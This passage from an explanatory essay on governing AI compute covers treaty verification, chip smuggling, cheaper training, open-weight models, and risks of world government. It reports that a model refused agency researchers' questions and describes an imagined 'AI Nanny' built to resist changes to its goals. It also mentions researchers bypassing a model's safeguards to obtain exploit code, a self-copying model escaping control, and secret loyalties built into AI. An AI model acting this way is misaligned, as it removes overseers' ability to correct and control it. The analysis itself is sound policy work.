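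Each of the four sites would use about 10 gigawatt-hours to train the model. A smaller cluster is harder to notice because it uses that energy more slowly. The wait is an obstacle, since a model that took eight years to train would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

The newest models also take far more than 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Ten thousand H100s would take about four years to do that much computation. To finish in one year, a secret project would need about 40,000 H100s and 56 megawatts of power.

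### Six ways to check

The treaty depends on rivals being able to check one another without stealing one another's models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how they might do this, using the literature and 18 interviews with experts. They write that inspectors have to confirm both that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and that nobody has a large undeclared one.

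They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep signed records of their work | Basic versions on sale, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Network taps | Sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Mostly designs |
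| Sensors and repeat runs | Compare power use with the declared work, and rerun parts of it | Simple sensors exist, but the methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

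Some of the technology has had a first trial. Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips, can let one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could show roughly where a chip was. These are useful steps, but both relied on the cooperation of the model's or chip's owner.

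Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could bypass the technical layers until engineers have done much more research, construction and testing. This work has received little money. They list $4.1 million in grants for one promising family of devices in 2024, enough to buy about 130 H100 chips, and expected funding of $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware in 2025.

Installing the devices would cost much more. Precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making millions of these devices. If the chips themselves needed replacing, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A few technology companies spend several times that much on data centres in a year.

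Using several layers should catch more violations. If each of the six had an even chance of detecting a violation, and they failed independently, a cheat would escape only once in 64 attempts. But a police state could frighten its scientists into silence, which would make whistleblowing and interviews useless. With four layers left, the cheat would escape once in 16 attempts. Baker and colleagues add that a sensible cheat would look for the weakest part of the system, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if nobody could find the undeclared ones.

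*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes chip tracking as one of several abilities that governments would need. They would also have to control chip factories, protect model weights from theft and limit some kinds of research. Most of these tasks have precedents in other industries. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

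No comparable body inspects AI data centres. The European Union requires developers to notify it of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but does not ban them. Chipmakers keep sales records, and cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents. An authority could build a register from this information fairly quickly. Developing instruments that both American and Chinese officials trusted would take longer.

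Barnett describes a crude alternative for the meantime, in which governments disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. This would require almost no new technology, but the chips would stop earning money and people would lose the services that ran on them.

### The leaking embargo

The closest thing to a working system of chip control is the American embargo on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

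Other estimates are no more precise. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, but they give no source for the figure.

According to a forecast cited by Baker and colleagues, Nvidia was due to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The median estimate of smuggling equals 7 to 9 per cent of that, although smugglers also dealt in other chips. This would be a modest leak by the standards of most embargoes. But even the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, could perform 10^25 operations in a month if they were all H100s in one well-connected cluster. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, so the total is a poor guide to the size of any single project.

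American prosecutors have brought several cases. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through other countries. Authorities stopped two further shipments. In December prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

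In March 2026, prosecutors brought a larger case, charging a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They alleged that the group used dummy servers to mislead auditors. They did not charge Super Micro itself. If the allegations are true, an authority could not rely on sales records or machine counts, and its inspectors would have to test whether the chips were real.

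The US government has also changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply with most of them. In April the Trump administration had restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but it allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it decided to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and set out the conditions in January 2026. By November it was tightening the rules again, with the limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres.

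The embargo is an imperfect test of the treaty because the two have different purposes. American officials want to keep China behind, so Chinese companies with ordinary uses for the chips have a reason to buy them illegally. Under the treaty, those companies could buy chips openly and use them under supervision, which should leave smugglers with fewer customers. The embargo also does little about misuse in the United States, where a criminal can buy an H100 without telling the government what it is for.

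### Would anyone find a hidden data centre?

How easily a hidden data centre could be found depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are informed judgements, not results from a trial in which one team hid data centres and another looked for them.

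Their timetable reflects the same uncertainty. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding everything above the legal limit of 16 chips would take two years. Most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors could account for most of the world's compute long before they had found most of the clusters.

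Satellites would provide the first clues to where data centres are. Large data centres need substations and transmission lines, and they give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Other industries also use a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it was still producing aluminium. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement, since a state could disguise a site. But disguising it would take more money and more people, any of whom might expose it.

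Investigators could also compare the sales records of chipmakers and server companies with the register, and look for buyers whose chips were missing from it. Even a secret government programme would probably have bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. This method is weakest when chips have been smuggled, and a country with its own chip factories could falsify their sales records.

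The last source of evidence is the people who work on a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and those numbers exclude many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each person on a secret project had a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 76 per cent with 287 people, 35 per cent with 85 and about 10 per cent with 20.

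Nobody knows the true rate, and it must vary enormously between countries, as the long silence of the Soviet biological weapons staff suggests. Projects may also need fewer people as AI models take over more of the programming. But leading researchers are few and well known. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best ones without anyone noticing.

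Detection is therefore most promising for the projects that need the most compute. A secret attempt to match Grok 4 in a year would need the 40,000 H100s and 56 megawatts worked out above, which is well within the range that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find. But about 80 chips, costing $2.5 million at 2025 prices, would be enough to exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a year. A search for buildings would probably miss such a small cluster, so the authority would have to stop people from collecting the chips.

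### What a world government could do better

A world government could track chips across borders. American authorities need other countries' help to trace a server after it reaches South-East Asia, and those countries may value the trade more than the embargo. A world government could demand every reseller's records and inspect any warehouse. It would also avoid the problem of Taiwan's disputed status. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, like the one under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

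Under a world government, laboratories in Shanghai and California would also face the same inspectors, and neither would have a rival government urging it to build a separate supply chain. Under the treaty, a country that felt cheated could leave and keep its chips and factories. The United States or China could refuse to let inspectors into a military data centre, and Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips before any agreement takes effect. A world government could order the data centre opened and seize the stockpile, but only if its own regional officials obeyed.

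Those powers would help least with small clusters. A world government would have better records than today's authorities but no better way to detect 80 chips in a basement. It would also have no record of where chips had gone if they had already been lost track of through smuggling or careless resale. A regional government that wanted to hide a data centre could still threaten the centre's staff and falsify its power bills.

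A world government's inspectors would also struggle to judge what chips were being used for, because a data centre training a model for hospitals looks much like one training a model for hackers. Inspectors could sometimes tell the difference by reading the code and data. But under a limit like the treaty's, they would have no access to anyone running a copied model on 16 chips or fewer.

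## How cheaper training and copied models weaken control

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less, so a limit that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. Once someone has trained such a model, a copy of it can run on a far smaller machine than the one used to train it.

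Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they decided to in a few years. He starts from a regime much like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, lists 15 developments that could make it fail, and judges how easy each would be to reverse.

| Group | What could go wrong | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | They lose track of old or new chips, or owners defeat the monitoring | Lost chips with difficulty, failed monitoring more easily |
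| Training limits | Training gets more efficient, new methods need less of it, it spreads over many small sites, or research bans fail | Efficiency and new methods almost never, the others with difficulty |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one, releases it, or releases one that can run without people | Almost never |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies lobby, states refuse inspection, nobody punishes cheats, or alliances shift | Dependence and shifting alliances with difficulty, the others more easily |

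Barnett is most hopeful about political setbacks, because a government that refuses inspectors can change its mind. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. The developments he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve information that people can copy, such as a better training method or a model file. This weakens the case for a world government, because its clearest advantage, the power to overrule a state that refused inspection, would help most with the setbacks that are already easiest to reverse.

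These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could help build a harmful system or be modified into one. Under that definition, governments would have to act well before anyone had a model that could itself help to kill millions.

### The same ability from less compute

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for improvements that let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods contribute. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

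If the computation needed to train a model falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log *k* / log *r* years to fall by a factor of *k*. A thousandfold fall takes 6.3 years if *r* is 3, 3.9 years if *r* is 6, and 1.7 years if *r* is 60. The table assumes that a certain dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train today.

| Operations needed | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
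|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 10^24, above which the draft treaty bans training | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^22, above which it monitors training | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 2.8 years |

Once the model needed only 10^22 operations, someone could train it in about a week on a cluster too small to be covered by the treaty.

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers can count different things. A study that includes better data and the later stages of training will find faster progress than one that looks only at the main stage. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. For example, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 with 3.3 × 10^24. Between these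 two models, the computation used fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year, and the fall for equal performance would be somewhat larger because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher.

Another pair of models gives a very different result. Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025 after about 5 × 10^26 training operations, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 the following January after about 5.8 × 10^24. An 86-fold fall in training compute in under seven months is far too fast to be a general trend. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, and the estimate of that amount is speculative.

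Even the slow rate undermines a fixed limit. On compute alone, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5, which scored 22 points higher.

An authority could lower its limit every year. To keep pace with progress of 3 times a year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years. That is roughly a ninth of what Microsoft used to train phi-3.5-mini, a small 2024 model, so the ban would catch a lot of harmless work. At 60 times a year, the limit would have to fall to about 10^15, which a single H100 can perform in about a second. Progress that fast presumably can't last for five years, but nobody knows where it would stop.

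Andrea Miotti writes in Persuasion that the resources needed to build superintelligence could shrink within a few years until monitoring became impossible, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much compute the first one would take. The resources needed for lesser abilities that already exist are also shrinking, and for those we know how much compute was needed at first.

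### Why a limit on training leads to limits on research

Barnett concludes that governments would need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would aim the restrictions at work that makes AI more capable in general and at methods that help developers get around the limits. Officials could track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work.

Under separate governments, a researcher could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a state might keep inspectors out of its classified programmes. Even a state with no secret programme would struggle to prove that it had none. A world government would leave researchers nowhere to move to and could demand access to any laboratory. But one person may need no laboratory to devise a cheaper training method, at least until it has to be tested. The same method may reduce the cost of training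 both a medical model and a dangerous one. Banning it would restrict what scientists may think about and publish, which many people would find harder to accept than a register of chips.

Even imperfect restrictions could be useful. Researchers test new methods by training models, so capping training and cutting off access to other people's papers would slow them down. Progress under a ban would probably be slower than any of the historical estimates. This argument fails if AI models take over the research, because interviewing scientists would then reveal little about it. Partly for that reason, Barnett counts models that can do this research as dangerous.

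Developers are also learning to spread a single training run over many small sites, so a rule based on the size of each site could miss the whole run. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. All of these would mean monitoring more ordinary computer users, and he accepts that a competent adversary might still deceive the internet providers.

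A developer may also get better results from an existing model by letting it run longer on each problem, as "reasoning" models do. A limit on training compute would not cover this. Barnett treats it as a more speculative threat than better training, because if a model needed a large cluster to become dangerous this way, inspectors might already be watching that cluster.

### One terabyte

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive and takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit per second. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory and could hold such a model. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on an unmonitored cluster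 too.

A company that trained a dangerous model and then decided to destroy it would have to delete many copies. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over different chips, and developers repeatedly save the unfinished model during training. As with PGP, finding nearly every copy would not be enough. Even if the company destroyed every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival state, much as Iraq could not prove that it had no biological weapons left. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

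Barnett expects that a developer could extract a model's weights from secure hardware much more easily than outsiders could steal them, since it controls the building and the machines. He would therefore have governments monitor how a company uses its chips as soon as it has trained a dangerous model, and keep watching for copies leaving its premises. Even this monitoring might start too late, because someone could already have taken a copy.

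The chance of containing a leaked model depends on how far it has spread. If a thief has shared it with a few associates, the police may be able to reach them all, but they could not be sure that nobody had passed it on. If thousands of strangers have downloaded it, the authorities would have to control every machine that could run it. That would mean extending the rules from a few hundred large sites to clusters of a dozen chips, and perhaps in time to home computers.

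The worst case on Barnett's list is a dangerous model that could find computers to run on and copy itself without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop such a model, including shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Those measures might still fail because some data centres have shielding, and they would do enormous damage to everything else that depends on electricity.

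### How soon the public gets a frontier model

Nobody needs to steal a model if a developer publishes one that is nearly as good. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The gap on the Capabilities Index averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

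Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of Epoch's statistical samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. Companies sometimes hold back their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

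*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares open and closed models at computer intrusion, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

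The longest simulation described has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. Built-in safeguards barely hindered the testers.

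In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appeared to be narrowing, though that may since have stopped. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests, but AISI had already warned that open models might not repeat the big jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out.

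Most people still can't run a model that needs a dozen expensive chips, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that is still true, gaming computers could have an ability by the end of next year that only a few companies can offer today. A small model that matches an older one on tests may be less useful in practice, but its owner can run it as often as they like without any company seeing what they ask.

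### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much more control a government has over a model that runs on a company's servers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

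Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

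Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic retested the examples and said that several weaker models could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses more innocent requests from programmers.

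The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

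If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them, and the order would not have recalled those copies. Anthropic could not have added a better filter to them afterwards. The order also did not affect Kimi K2.7, and Moonshot had published the weights of the two previous versions. If Anthropic's tests were right, the suspension kept the reported ability from law-abiding customers while leaving it available elsewhere.

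Anthropic had an interest in saying that the problem was minor. But CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government may also have had reasons it did not publish. The episode is good evidence that officials can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, but much weaker evidence that they will choose the right model to withdraw.

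A world government could give such an order to Moonshot as easily as to Anthropic, and it could forbid all companies from publishing dangerous weights. National rules are much weaker. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

### Using the head start

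Large companies and governments usually get each new ability before criminals do, so they can use the delay to fix the systems that the new model could attack. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to security partners for this purpose. The head start may be longer than the measured lag, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

Defenders have many weaknesses to repair. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of America's National Security Agency, as confirming that an earlier version of Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti does not describe the circumstances, which were presumably an authorised test. If an intelligence agency's systems were that weak, an ordinary hospital or water company, with far fewer engineers, can hardly be better protected.

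Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, a researcher on AI risk, thought this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

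Security fixes can themselves give attackers information. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A lead of several months greatly helps a browser maker that can find a flaw and deliver the fix before anyone else notices, but it does little for anyone who installs updates late.

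The head start is probably more useful in computing than in biology, where Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That was extraordinarily fast, but it still took longer than any lag measured in 2026. AISI's figures cover only cyber skills, so the lag for biological knowledge could be longer or shorter.

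### What a downloaded model does not supply

Someone with a copy of a dangerous model may still lack the laboratory, materials or skill that a biological attack requires. Most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues lacked the skill, and so did Aum Shinrikyo's biologists. Each thing an attacker still needs gives the authorities another chance to intervene, for example when a supplier screens a DNA order.

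This is a good reason not to treat every leaked model as a catastrophe. It also suggests that an authority that can't recall a leaked model should put more effort into laboratories and their suppliers. But both conclusions depend on AI remaining a poor substitute for skill.

The argument is weaker for computer crime, because an attacker works with a computer and other people's software rather than a laboratory and physical materials. He may still need stolen passwords, a way to collect the money and enough chips to run the model at scale, but these are all easier to get than a working knowledge of virology. Someone using a model that could help build more powerful AI would also need little besides compute.

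### Stopping before training

Barnett proposes preventing anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so that there is nothing to steal, publish or delete. People could keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous, so the rules would burden the public less than a ban on using AI.

It is hard to know when to stop. Barnett admits that there are no clear signs of an approaching point of no return, and he concludes that governments should act early. Acting early makes sense if the worst models would be as dangerous as he fears, but it also means giving up some models that would have been harmless and useful. A country that expected great benefits from the next model would have a strong reason to call it safe.

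He therefore recommends preparations that fall short of a halt. Governments could make new chips report their location in order to function, and steer small customers towards renting chips from cloud companies rather than buying. They could also keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, and require developers to report new abilities, accidents and stocks of chips. These steps would be fairly cheap, and most would be easy to undo. But they would also make private users more dependent on a few large companies, and foreign governments more dependent on whoever controls the chips.

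A halt on training also has to keep working for as long as the danger lasts. At first, inspectors would be looking for giant data centres, which are easy to find. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by even a factor of 3 a year, within a decade or so they would have to look for small clusters, unless the research restrictions hold. Meanwhile, people who had already downloaded a model could keep modifying it, and some versions could become more dangerous than the original.

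## The risk that the authority itself misuses its power

An authority looking for small clusters of chips would need the right to enter offices and homes, and officials allowed to search a home for chips could also read the owner's letters. A government could use against its opponents most of the powers that stop evasion.

| Gap in the controls | Power that would narrow it | How a government could abuse the power |
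|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | A register of every advanced chip | Deny computing power to critics |
| Cheaper training methods | Interviews with researchers and limits on publication | Silence universities |
| Copied models | Searches of private computers | Read opponents' files and messages |
| Attackers who prepare in secret | Constant surveillance | Find anyone who organises a protest |
| A region that hides a data centre | Armed force that no region can resist | Crush a region that wants self-rule |

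Some of these powers are more dangerous than others. Officials would learn almost nothing about private people from a register of chips in large data centres, but nearly everything from constant surveillance. The dilemma is worst with the last few evaders, because catching them takes the most intrusive powers.

The abuse may also come long after the government acquires the power. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined a law requiring every home to have cameras that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey that law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if a later government panicked or meant harm. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

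He also lists harms that could happen without a dictator. People who think everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything unusual, and an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide.

### Why a world tyranny might last

Kant, who wanted a federation of free states, warned in 1795 that one state ruling all peoples would become a "soulless despotism". He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so the despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. That was reasonable when orders travelled by horse, but a government with cameras and AI everywhere might not weaken with distance, and its despotism could last much longer than Kant expected.

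The economist Bryan Caplan explains how a totalitarian world government might last. A totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that while freer countries exist, such regimes must either expose future leaders to foreign ideas, which may destroy their faith in the regime, or fall dangerously behind their rivals. Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Soviet Communist Party and then loosened its control of the country, is an obvious example of a leader who lost that faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out dissenting ideas at much less risk to itself.

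Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. The main technological danger, in his view, is anything that solves the problem of succession, such as a treatment that kept a dictator alive for centuries. An AI that kept enforcing the dictator's wishes after he died might also solve it.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes outside pressure that a world government would not face. Rivals overthrew Nazi Germany by force, and the example of freer societies encouraged unrest and reform in the Soviet bloc. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* mainly objects that people could not leave. The essay supports globalisation, so its argument does not depend on attachment to the nation state.

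In an extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He also argued that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily lead to totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat.

The argument holds if a totalitarian world government would last much longer than the tyrannies of the twentieth century, which is plausible because it would face no outside pressure. There is little historical evidence that it could last a thousand years, because every totalitarian state so far has had rivals. Rivals can also help a dictator by giving him an enemy to blame. A world government could break up from within, as the Soviet Union did along the borders of its republics, which would create rivals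 again.

### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

Several regimes have fallen because their own forces stopped obeying. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after being ordered to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Manila in 1986, troops refused to attack civilians protecting rebel soldiers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled. In Moscow in 1991, commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed. Refusal is an unreliable protection, since most of the Chinese soldiers sent to clear Tiananmen Square in 1989 obeyed, but a dictator can never be certain that his troops will shoot.

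Dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads some power through society. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people with systems that obey only one person. Somebody could also build a secret loyalty into a system that others trusted, or keep the most useful abilities for a small group. A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a world government, because a parliament might think it controlled the police when a few engineers did.

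Watching the world at the Stasi's ratio of watchers to citizens would take about 136 million people, but the High-tech Panopticon, a surveillance system Bostrom imagines, might need only about 280,000 officers. A tyrant could find 280,000 loyal people much more easily than 136 million.

Replacing soldiers would be harder. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in February 2026 that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. A world government founded today would still need human troops, but one meant to last for centuries would presumably still exist when AI became reliable enough to replace them.

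### Who decides what an AI may refuse

AI models can also refuse some orders, because developers train them to. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over who should set those limits.

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) ruled out using them for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War insisted on "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. In *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*, Ford (2026) also reported that officials had threatened to compel Anthropic under Cold War-era legislation.

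The department had not announced a plan for mass surveillance of Americans, so the dispute is better evidence that officials wanted no outside limits than that they intended such surveillance. But "lawful" uses can still include extensive surveillance. Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, for millions of people at once.

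In March the Defense Department barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the result. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of these designations. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted the department's right to choose its suppliers but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government.

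On 25 September an appeals court upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the judges decided that the law depended on what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that lives might be lost if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

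In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

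The officials had reason to fear unreliable models on a battlefield. But a tyrant would also consider a model unreliable if it refused to help jail dissidents, and a rule against unreliable models would exclude it too. Anthropic could at least sue, publish its objections and keep selling to other customers. Under a world government, it would have no foreign courts or customers, and strict licensing might leave only a few companies able to refuse.

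A company's refusal is a weak safeguard, since the government can buy from a competitor. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the digital-rights group EFF blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws and leaving the public to rely on the whims of private companies.

### The AI Nanny

Some people would take the decision away from both governments and companies. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge force of robots. This "AI Nanny" would stop people from developing dangerous technologies while they worked out how to build still more intelligent machines safely.

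The governing AI's built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity. It would strongly resist changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would also avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that people will become less able to monitor them. He thought the AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stayed friendly. He also thought it would be undesirable to ban new technology permanently.

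He accepted that his plan would need a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install the AI without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more than they do now. If one party acted alone, the AI's builders could write its goals in their own favour.

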